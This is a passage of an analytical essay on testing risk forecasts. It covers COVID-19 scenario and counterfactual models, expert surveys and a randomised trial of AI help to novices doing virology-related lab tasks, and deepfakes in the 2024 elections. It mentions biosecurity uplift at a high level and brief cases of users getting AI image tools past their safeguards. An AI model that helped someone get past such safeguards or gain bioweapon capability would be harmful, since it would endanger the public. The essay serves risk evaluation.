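The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub offered a better test because it repeatedly published conditional projections and recorded their conditions. Between February 2021 and November 2022, four to nine teams per round projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths in each state for three to twelve months ahead. The Hub combined their projections into an ensemble. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) covers the 14 rounds that the Hub released.

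Every round after the first had a 2 × 2 design. The organizers chose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the contagiousness of a new variant, and set two levels for each. The teams made projections for each of the four resulting scenarios.

Such a projection can miss because the scenario didn't match events or because the model projected the wrong consequences from it, and Howerton and colleagues evaluated these two errors separately. They judged the scenarios by whether the two levels bracketed the true value. For example, scenarios that put vaccine coverage at 70% and 80% bracket an actual coverage of 75% but not 85%. The 14 rounds had 28 pairs of levels. Howerton and colleagues had data to check 19 pairs, and 14 of those bracketed the true value. They could not check any of the pairs about restrictions such as closures and distancing, which are the assumptions that matter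 most when judging a warning about policy.

The scenarios also went out of date in 7 of the 14 rounds, after 22 weeks on average, because variants that the organizers hadn't foreseen overturned their assumptions. Childs, Kain and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of long-term non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 epidemic dynamics and control*, found a similar limit when they revisited their own early model of a Californian county. Versions fitted between late April and late May 2020 predicted the epidemic well through June, but missed the summer rise after officials relaxed the stay-at-home order.

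To judge the models, Howerton and colleagues excluded the weeks after an unforeseen variant took over and, for the remaining weeks, kept only the scenarios closest to what happened. This left 31% of all combinations of scenario and week. They measured how often the outcome fell inside the 95% interval, which should contain it 95% of the time. They also used the weighted interval score, which penalizes an interval for being wide and for missing the outcome. In the lower half of the table, a ratio below 1 means the Hub's ensemble did better than the alternative.

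| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the ensemble's 95% interval | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes inside a typical single model's 95% interval | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Ensemble's score relative to assuming no change from current levels | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Ensemble's score relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

About 21% of outcomes fell outside ranges that should have missed only 5%, so Howerton and colleagues are generous in describing the ensemble's coverage as near the target. Single models did far worse, with ranges that missed more than half of outcomes. The ensemble performed much better than an assumption of no change. It performed worse than the four-week forecasts, but those used much more recent data, since the Hub was often projecting several months ahead.

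The ensemble was weakest when cases, admissions or deaths were rising, which is when a warning is most useful. It identified only 24% of those periods. It did well on the first Omicron wave, helped by good early data from South Africa, but badly on Delta, even though the range of contagiousness assumed in the scenarios included Delta's. The scenarios whose assumptions were closest to what happened gave the best projections in only 57% of comparisons. In the other 43%, a scenario with less accurate assumptions, or one that a new variant had already made obsolete, did as well or better, so some of the successes were luck.

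This evidence covers only scenarios that roughly came true. A model can be well calibrated on those and still be wrong about the effect of a vaccine or a closure, which depends on the difference between a scenario with the measure and one without it. Howerton and colleagues say they did not assess that difference. They suggest rerunning the old models with corrected assumptions. This would better separate bad assumptions from bad modelling, but there would still be no observations of the scenario that did not happen.

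### Counting the deaths that didn't happen

In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), Seth Flaxman and colleagues estimated that interventions in eleven countries had averted about 3.1 million deaths by 4 May 2020, when the countries had recorded about 130,000. They worked backwards from deaths to infections and let the rate of transmission change only on the dates when governments introduced measures. Then they ran the model without any measures. The 3.1 million deaths equal about 0.8% of the countries' combined population of about 375 million. For that many people to die at a fatality rate of about 1%, most people in those countries would have had to catch the virus by early May.

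That year in *Nature*, Kristian Soltesz and colleagues objected that governments had introduced their measures within days of one another, so the data could not show which had worked. The model attributed most of the effect to lockdown in ten countries. In Sweden, which had no lockdown, it attributed most of the effect to a ban on public events, although such bans seemed to have little effect elsewhere. Vincent Chin and colleagues (2021) then applied another Imperial College model, which tracked people's movements, and found a much smaller benefit from lockdown. If two reasonable models of the same epidemic disagree that much, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of model.

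The model also lets transmission change only on the dates when a government acts, so its estimate of the government's effect includes the effect of any caution that people adopted on their own. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that transmission would have fallen somewhat without orders and that their figure for deaths without interventions was therefore too high. The 3.1 million is best read as a comparison with a Europe in which nobody reacted at all, which makes it weak evidence about what the lockdowns achieved.

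Ogden and colleagues, some of them at Canada's public health agency, estimated in 2022 that without restrictions or vaccines the country could have had up to 800,000 deaths. Vickers, Hardie and colleagues (2023) replied in *Counterfactuals of effects of vaccination and public health measures on COVID-19 cases* that "there is no way to demonstrate whether counterfactual scenarios are right or wrong". They argued that once the response began, nobody could observe what would have happened without it, and that simulations can't recover it.

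Critics of the Canadian model are right that nobody can observe the counterfactual outcome, but their own article shows that a counterfactual model can fail a test. They compared its simulation of what happened with Canada's records, about 9,000 cases and 98 deaths per 100,000 people by April 2022, and found both figures outside the model's range. If a model can't reproduce what happened, we have less reason to trust its estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The critics also pointed out that the simulated Canadians changed their behaviour only when the government told them to. We can also check the estimate of 800,000 deaths with arithmetic. It is about 2% of the population, so it requires a fatality rate of at least 2%, or many people catching the virus more than once.

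Other parts of the reply are weaker. Vickers and colleagues find it an amazing coincidence that provinces with different measures all had nearly normal death rates, but any measures that stopped most infections would have had that effect. They also cite papers promoting ivermectin, which later failed in large trials, as evidence that doctors had effective early treatments.

### People respond without orders

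Both the European and the Canadian estimates assume that people would not have responded to the epidemic without a policy. Schulte, Leithäuser and Mohring (2026) tried to separate the effect of official rules from that of people's own caution in *Estimating the effect of self-protection on transmission dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 in Germany*, using data from four German states in 2021. Their model multiplies the transmission rate by two factors. The first represents the rules and changes only when they change. The second represents voluntary caution and falls as Covid-19 patients fill intensive care beds. When intensive care was at its fullest, voluntary caution cut the transmission that remained after the effect of the rules by 68% to 82%, depending on the state, although for most of the year it reduced transmission less than the rules did.

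An invented example shows how much leaving out people's caution can distort a counterfactual. Suppose each infected person would infect four others if nobody reacted, caution cuts that by 70%, and rules halve what is left. Each infected person then infects an average of 4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.6 others, and the epidemic shrinks. Without the rules, the average would be 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, and the epidemic would grow slowly, with one case leading to about 2.5 new cases in the fifth round of infection. An analyst who leaves out caution would put the average without rules at 4, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 new cases in that round. The rules were necessary to shrink the epidemic in both versions, but the analyst has exaggerated what they prevented about 400-fold.

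When Schulte and colleagues removed either the rules or the caution from their model, infections rose far above the recorded numbers. They conclude that Germany needed both. How much each contributed is uncertain, because case counts reflect only their combined effect. The researchers separated the two by assuming that caution follows hospital occupancy in the same way all year. They also had no data from a period with full hospitals and no rules, so their simulation of that situation extrapolates beyond their data, and they warn against taking its exact numbers seriously.

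### What carries over to estimates about AI

The Hub's separation of scenarios from models would work for almost any estimate of harm from AI. Forecasters could give a low and a high value for each important assumption, such as how many people can use an AI system or how quickly companies fix security flaws. Reviewers could then check whether the actual values fell within those ranges before they judged the reasoning. The test that Sierra Leone's figure failed also applies to AI. If a harm turns out larger with mitigation than the forecasters projected without it, they underestimated the danger or the mitigation didn't work.

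The baseline for an estimate of AI-enabled harm needs as much care as the baseline for an epidemic projection. A bank that loses money to cloned voices will change how it verifies callers, even if no regulator requires it to. An estimate of what a new law would prevent should therefore include those changes in its baseline.

Other advantages of epidemiology are harder to reproduce. American hospitals reported admissions every week. Statistics on fraud and employment also appear regularly, but they rarely show whether AI was the cause, and for an AI-enabled epidemic there is no series of past events to count. Epidemiologists also know how an infection leads to further infections, so a few lines of arithmetic could show that isolating 70% of patients would end the Ebola epidemic. Nobody has a comparable formula for converting an AI system's test results into a number of attacks, and attackers,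 unlike viruses, read about the defences and plan around them. New AI models may also make an estimate obsolete, just as new variants made half of the Hub's rounds obsolete.

The loss of repetition may matter most. Howerton and colleagues could measure coverage because they had 14 rounds, dozens of places and hundreds of weeks. A single warning about a catastrophe can be checked against one outcome at most. Scoring short-range estimates only partly makes up for this. CDC's Ebola model came within 9% of the reported cases in both countries about two weeks ahead, but four months ahead its figure for Liberia was 28 times too high for what actually happened.

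## Estimates of AI-enabled epidemics and a laboratory test of one assumption

Nobody is known to have started an epidemic with the help of AI, so researchers have estimated the risk by asking experts and by multiplying guesses about how many people could make a dangerous virus and how many would try. In 2025, a research group ran an experiment to test one of those guesses, that AI can make a novice competent in a laboratory.

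### The survey of experts

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.) Participants estimated how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how that likelihood would change if AI reached certain abilities by early 2026, and if companies and governments took certain precautions.

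| What the experts had to assume | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers. The precautions in the last row are fairly demanding. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the non-profit that ran the survey, developers of the most advanced models would have to keep them proprietary, so that nobody could download and alter them. Developers would also have to protect the models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Major economies would have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

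This design suits a self-defeating estimate, because the last two rows give the risk without and with the precautions, like the hydrologists' 60% and 10%. A year without such an epidemic wouldn't refute the 1.25% estimate if the precautions were in place. A government can also see how much the precautions would reduce the risk, which a single forecast wouldn't show.

The 1.5% is harder to interpret because it assumes that AI matches virologists but doesn't specify how anyone responds. An expert who expects companies to tighten their safeguards as soon as that happens will give a lower figure than one who assumes that nobody reacts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a similar disagreement about larger catastrophes, in which some forecasters expected early warning events to lead to protective rules before the worst could happen.

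Some of the rise in the estimate from 0.3% to 1.5% may also reflect AI advances other than the tested skill. An expert told that AI had matched virologists by early 2026 would infer that AI was advancing quickly in general, including in ways the test doesn't measure. A company that removed only this skill from its models might then lower the risk by less than the table suggests.

### A condition that AI had already met

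The test in the second row is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed it. *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that three dozen leading virologists scored 22% on average when they answered portions of it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, considers the test much more informative about real risk than other common biology tests, partly because it targets *tacit knowledge*, know-how usually picked up by working in a laboratory.

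Most respondents expected AI to match the top team only after 2030. This was the one part of their estimate that anybody could check quickly. Williams and colleagues tested it with SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025, so the forecasters were badly wrong. AI had probably also met another of the survey's thirteen conditions, a strong score on long written questions about biological threats.

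Taken literally, the survey now implies a risk of 1.5% for 2028. But later that year, the institute put nearly the same question to a new panel of 77 superforecasters and experts, and their median answer was again 0.3%, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median was no higher even though the new question was broader, since it also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage.

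The new panel may not have known about the o3 result, or may have been less worried about biology from the start. It may have counted on the safeguards that AI companies were adding by then. Or people may find a test score more alarming when they imagine it than when it arrives. We can't tell from the surveys which of these explanations apply, but the surveys do show that we shouldn't assume experts will still hold a conditional view once the condition is met.

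### Why waiting can't settle it

Suppose somebody thinks that 0.3% and 1.5% are equally likely to be the true annual risk and waits to see which is right. A year without an epidemic has a probability of 0.997 if the lower figure is right and 0.985 if the higher one is. Each quiet year therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by 0.997 / 0.985 = 1.0122. The number of quiet years, n, needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 is given by

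1.0122ⁿ = 20, so n = ln 20 / ln 1.0122 = 3.00 / 0.0121 ≈ 250.

After ten years without an epidemic, the odds would be only 1.13 to 1. An epidemic would probably occur within 250 years, since even at 0.3% a year the chance of at least one is about 53%. A single epidemic wouldn't be conclusive, because it is five times as likely in any given year under the higher figure and so would shift the odds toward that figure by a factor of five. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant for 250 years, but AI companies replace their models every few months.

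Scoring the estimates has the same problem. After one quiet year, the Brier score is 0.000009 for the 0.3% estimate and 0.000225 for the 1.5% estimate, a difference too small to show which estimate was better. It would take about 350 quiet years to check whether the precautions had cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

### Righetti's model

An alternative is to break the risk into steps and check the ones we can. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had called for this kind of work. It found no detailed model or data showing how access to information through AI makes an attack more likely, and noted that getting information is only one step toward an attack.

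Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, built such a model for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. It has six parameters:

- the number of people with a given level of education
- the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory
- the share who would get past practical obstacles such as the police
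- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic
- the number of deaths if it does

Righetti estimated these from past attacks, comparable events in other fields, interviews and a forecasting survey. He then asked what would change if AI crossed two thresholds and nobody took further precautions. AI crosses the first if, in a randomised trial, it raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make influenza virus. It crosses the second if a panel of experts judges its help with attack plans satisfactory. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the report and gave their own figures. The 90% ranges are in brackets.

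| | Without the new AI abilities | With them |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out such an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Annual chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
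| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold in this model, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people have less training and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try. He estimates 0.3 attempts a year per million biologists with laboratory PhDs, and only 0.06 per million science and engineering graduates, even with AI's help.

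These rates are the weakest part of the model. Righetti gives an attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so an annual risk of about 1% requires roughly a 5% chance of an attack. With 981,000 capable people, that means about one attack a year for every 20 million of them. There are too few historical cases to measure such a rate, and if it were ten times lower, the estimated risk would be ten times lower too. Righetti's ranges reflect this uncertainty. The bottom of his range with the new abilities, 0.15%, is the same as his central estimate without them.

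The reviewers' agreement with Righetti is only somewhat reassuring, since they gave their figures while reviewing his. His 0.15% and the survey's 0.3% are estimates of different risks. Righetti considers only deliberate attacks by individuals and tiny groups, while Parry and colleagues' definition of a human-caused outbreak also includes laboratory accidents.

The model has two published sets of figures. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a web summary by the non-profit that published the report, gives Righetti's own estimate as a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year or $120 billion. The full report gives 0.15% to 1.0%, or 12,000 additional deaths and about $100 billion. The summary implies $12 million per death and the report about $8 million, so rounding doesn't explain the difference. The summary's percentages match the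 reviewers' medians in the full report, so it may describe an earlier draft or a later revision that moved towards the reviewers. It is unclear which version came later, because the summary is undated and the full report can only be dated to July 2025 or after, from a White House document it cites. The full report is better to cite because it shows every parameter behind the result.

Other groups are building similar models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to assign each parameter a value for every level of AI ability, using panels of human experts and AI models that act as experts. Adding more panels of either kind doesn't add observations of the steps themselves.

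### Testing one step in a laboratory

Of the steps in Righetti's model, AI is most likely to change the share of people who could make a virus. Researchers can test this step without waiting for an attack. They want to measure *uplift*, which is how much AI raises a person's success at a task above what they achieve with other resources.

Between June and August 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the largest such test, which Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to work with the internet and leading AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that stand in for the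 work of making a virus. The three core tasks were cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

No government would run a randomized trial with an epidemic, but researchers can ethically choose at random which students get a chatbot. Hong and colleagues also gave the participants AI models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous conversations. Companies had begun to add these filters elsewhere, so the trial let researchers observe, on a small scale, what happens without them while such conditions were disappearing outside the trial.

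The researchers' preregistered main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. In the table, a ratio above 1 favours the AI group. The intervals for cell culture are approximations from the success rates.

| | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.60) |
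| Cell culture, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (1.02–1.60) |
| All three core tasks, estimated by pooling every task | | | 1.32 (0.69–2.35) |
| A typical task, estimated by pooling every task | | | 1.42 (0.74–2.62) |

Success rates were higher with AI in four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant among all participants. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner and got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. These patterns suggest a modest benefit, but the researchers chose the pooled analysis only after seeing how few people succeeded, and the result for regular attenders leaves out everyone who dropped out.

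The trial found no significant difference, but only nine people completed the core tasks, so it could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

The trial is more informative about Righetti's threshold, which is in percentage points. Only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, so even doubling that rate would have added less than 7 points. Based on the nine successes, a standard 95% interval for the difference in success rates runs from about 10 points worse with AI to about 7 points better. A 10-point gain on these tasks in eight weeks is therefore unlikely, but the tasks were simpler than making influenza, and the researchers supplied the materials.

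### The forecasts of the trial

Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The table gives each group's median prediction of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
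| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The superforecasters' medians came closest, the virologists' were furthest off, and the biosecurity experts' fell in between. The virologists may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. With so few forecasters, though, the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The virologists mostly misjudged how well novices would do in general, rather than how much AI would help them. Their medians imply that AI would raise success by a third, which is close to the pooled estimate of 1.32, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it.

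Hong and colleagues also misjudged the difficulty. They planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed, so it was too small.

In the first survey, forecasters expected AI to take much longer than it did to match virologists on a test. In the second, they greatly overestimated how much AI would help a novice in a laboratory. Correcting only the first error would have raised an estimate of the risk, while correcting only the second would have lowered it.

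### How the risk estimates moved

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, this time knowing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

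The small change makes sense if novices with chatbots account for only part of the risk. Skilled biologists, states and laboratory accidents could all cause an outbreak, and forecasters learned little about any of them from the trial. The estimates also moved closer together. In the first survey, the middle half of the answers had ranged 200-fold, from 0.005% to 1%. But the forecasters saw one another's answers as well as the results, so some of the agreement may be conformity.

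Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if a repeat of the trial with newer models found a large effect. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, the median estimate would slightly more than double, from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. Experts in the earlier survey had given almost the same estimate, 1.25%, if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. The two conditions differ, and agreement between the panels isn't evidence that either is right, but it suggests that the figure isn't peculiar to one survey.

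These answers make the next trial more useful than a bare risk estimate would. The forecasters have said in advance which result would worry them and by how much, so an unwelcome result will be harder to explain away. The trial can't test how laboratory skill translates into epidemics. Waiting won't show whether 0.2% was an improvement on 0.3% either, since telling the two apart at odds of 20 to 1 would take about 3,000 years without such an epidemic.

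### Objections to relying on the trial

A trial of computer-based work had very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight sets of biology questions relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. AI models working alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as effectively as they could have.

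The two trials don't contradict each other, because answering a question about an experiment is different from carrying one out. They do disagree about which result better predicts what a would-be attacker could do. One view is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge that text can't convey. In the Active Site trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and people who used AI more did no better at cell culture. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group's belief that AI was helping them declined, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. (People aren't good at judging their own unobserved branch either.)

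The other view is that the AI models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was often incorrect, whereas models from 2026 were more accurate. If these errors were the main obstacle, the trial's result may already be out of date, but better advice will help less if the main obstacle was that participants lacked manual skill.

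Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that lab inexperience is weak protection in any case, because the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard without a mentor. Automation could also make manual skill less important. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of computer-based biology tasks on which leading AI models match or beat experts, includes a demonstration in which an AI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully.

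The choice of participants also matters, because AI may help trained people more than beginners. Someone with a biology degree can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. The evidence review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also concludes that uplift may depend on what the user already knows. Righetti assumes that AI would double the share of biology PhDs who could make a virus, from 20% to 40%, but no comparable laboratory trial has tested experts.

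Participants also had only 39 four-hour sessions and weren't allowed to study between them, while a determined attacker could work for a year. With more time, the AI group's faster progress through the early stages might have led to more completed tasks, but the internet group would have benefited too.

Some of the trial's simplifications may make it overstate the danger. Participants had a working laboratory and all the materials, worked on separate tasks instead of one long project, and used AI models without the filters that the public faces. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and it would be equally wrong to treat it as a typical one.

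Nobody appears to have repeated the trial, which cost $1.9 million, with 2026 models. Righetti, who worked on the trial, recommends running one about every six months in an article for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The median prediction of Parry and colleagues' forecasters is that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one. The 2030 figure in particular may prove too low, given how far the earlier survey's respondents underestimated AI's progress on the virology test.

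### Testing the precautions

The survey's experts thought that safeguards and DNA screening would remove most of the added risk, and some precautions have followed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their safeguards in 2025, partly through risk levels they declared as a precaution. The Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab in 2026 with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The measures were a response to general worry about AI and biology, and there is no sign that any single estimate caused them.

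It is hard to judge either the danger or the effectiveness of the precautions from the absence of epidemics, but researchers can test the precautions one at a time. Almost 90% of the participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed despite the models' safeguards. This is some evidence against the 0.4% estimate, which assumes that safeguards work. It isn't conclusive, because the questions were about biology that has legitimate uses, and a safeguard that blocked all of it would also block medical research.

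A repeat of the laboratory trial could test the safeguards directly by adding a third group that uses AI models with their filters switched on. The difference between the two AI groups would measure how much the filters reduce the skill a novice gains from AI. Righetti notes that most of the cost of such a trial is fixed, so testing another AI model adds little to it. The third group would be informative only if the unfiltered models gave novices a clear advantage, which they didn't in 2025.

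## Warnings about deepfakes in the 2024 elections

A warning about elections should be easier to check than one about an AI-enabled epidemic, because elections happen often and such an epidemic may never happen. *Deepfakes* are realistic images, recordings or videos, made with AI, of people doing or saying things they never did or said. Before the 2024 elections, officials and researchers warned that deepfakes could mislead voters on a huge scale. Governments and companies took precautions and no such disaster followed, but people still disagree about whether the precautions were the reason.

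### What people predicted

On 10 January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks 2024* (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation (false information spread on purpose) as the world's biggest short-term risk. In an article on the ranking, the World Economic Forum (2024) linked this risk to generative AI and called it "one of the biggest ever challenges to the democratic process". Almost three billion people were due to vote over the next two years.

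Nobody can check that ranking against events. According to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, it came from a survey of 1,490 experts, who rated how severe each risk would be over one, two and ten years. A severity rating isn't a prediction of a specific event, so elections that pass without disruption can't contradict it. The survey also ranked AI-generated misinformation and disinformation second among the risks most likely to cause a global crisis in 2024, according to an analysis by the Munich Security Conference (2024). That claim is more definite because it has a date, but "crisis" is too vague to check.

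Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb". Researchers had warned in 2023 that AI could make foreign influence operations faster and cheaper, according to Tuquero (2024), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

In Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*, Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, says the nightmare was a "bombshell" fake appearing the day before an election, on the day itself or the day after. That scenario is specific enough to check, but Farid didn't put a probability on it, and he says he had worried more about a gradual build-up of propaganda.

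The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had argued that AI would not cause a "misinformation apocalypse", because it lowers the cost of producing false content but not of distributing it, as they recall in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. They were closer to the truth about 2024, although a prediction about an "apocalypse" is no easier to test than a comparison to an atomic bomb.

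A warning that someone could score might have read: "If platforms keep their present rules, there is a 5% chance that a court annuls a national election in 2024 because of a deepfake." That wording would also have made clear which events counted. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election after intelligence services reported a coordinated campaign on TikTok. Because the reports were mainly about networks of accounts and paid influencers, the annulment supports the general worry about disinformation but not the specific one about deepfakes.

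### What governments and companies did

In January 2024, up to 25,000 voters in New Hampshire received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the Democratic primary. A street magician had made the recording in 20 minutes at a cost of $1. The political consultant who hired him said he meant the call, the year's best-known election deepfake, as a warning about AI. On 8 February, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone networks, declared AI-generated voices in automated calls illegal. It later fined the consultant $6 million.

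Tuquero lists many other American responses. Sixteen states passed laws on AI in elections, many of which required labels on AI-made media close to a vote. The federal Election Assistance Commission gave election officials a toolkit for communicating with voters amid fabricated content. Meta required advertisers to disclose AI in political ads, TikTok began to label some AI content automatically, and OpenAI banned using its tools for campaigning and blocked images of real people. At the Munich Security Conference in February, major technology companies signed an accord promising to combat deceptive AI content in elections. The toolkit dates from August 2023, so at least some of this work began before the World Economic Forum published its ranking.

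The precautions had gaps. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders judge OpenAI's enforcement ineffective in *AI and the 2024 Elections* (Schneier on Security, 2024) and say that people widely used its tools for politics. PolitiFact's staff easily got Meta's AI to make images that could have supported the false story that Haitian immigrants were eating pets. OpenAI's systems refused about 250,000 requests for images of candidates, but we can't infer how many deceptive fakes that prevented, because many users may have wanted a joke and any of them could have tried another company's tool.

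### What researchers counted afterwards

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections around the world. They judged that 39 cases involved no intent to deceive. For example, some candidates had used AI to translate their speeches, and some chatbots had given wrong answers to sincere questions. For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated that making something similar without AI, such as by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each.

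The low cost is a good reason to doubt that AI made any one of these fakes possible. It is a weaker reason to dismiss AI's usefulness to someone who wants a thousand different fakes, which would cost $300,000 at $300 each but $1,000 at the magician's price of $1 each. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that the extra fakes would still need an audience.

Other counts also found little AI-generated content. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found 27 AI-generated items that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024. The News Literacy Project, an American education non-profit, collected about 1,000 pieces of misinformation about the US election, and 6% of them involved AI. *Cheap fakes*, which are misleading edits made without AI, were seven times as common. Meta reported that AI content about elections,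 politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms.

These counts include only fakes that somebody noticed. A post written by a chatbot looks much like any other post, and outsiders can't see what people send in private messages. Michigan Public quotes Zeve Sanderson of New York University, who said after the elections that researchers still had no rigorous sense of how people had used generative AI at scale.

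Comparing two lists can give a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. The German Marshall Fund, a think tank, listed 133 deepfakes related to the 2024 elections. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of WIRED's 78 cases were also on that list. The Fund's list would then have included 50 / 78 = 64% of WIRED's cases. If it included the same share of all cases, the total would be 133 / 0.64, or about 208. But if both lists relied on the same news reports, the overlap would be misleadingly large and the true total would be higher.

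Counting fakes also doesn't measure how many votes they changed. Days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fake recording appeared in which the leader of a liberal party seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The party then lost unexpectedly, and nobody knows whether the recording mattered. The Munich Security Conference compared election results with polls and found no clear sign that AI had swung any election by September 2024. That rules out a very large effect, but polls are often off by two or three percentage points, so the comparison wouldn't detect a fake that shifted the vote by one point, which could be enough to decide a close race.

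### Five explanations for a quiet year

Commentators have offered at least five reasons why deepfakes caused so little visible harm in 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan give the last one in the table. They argue that people look for claims that fit what they already believe, so more false content competes for the attention of the same partisans instead of persuading anyone new.

| Explanation | What it predicts for places with few rules | What it predicts for later elections |
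|---|---|---|
| The precautions worked | More deceptive fakes and more harm | Harm grows where precautions weaken |
| Campaigns feared the law or a backlash | More fakes wherever a campaign risks little | Use grows once the fear fades |
| The tools were too poor | No more convincing fakes than elsewhere | Harm grows everywhere as the tools improve |
| Older methods were good enough | Plenty of misinformation, mostly made without AI | AI replaces older methods as it gets cheaper, with little change in harm |
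| Demand limits misinformation | Perhaps more fakes, but hardly more people misled | Use can grow enormously while votes barely move |

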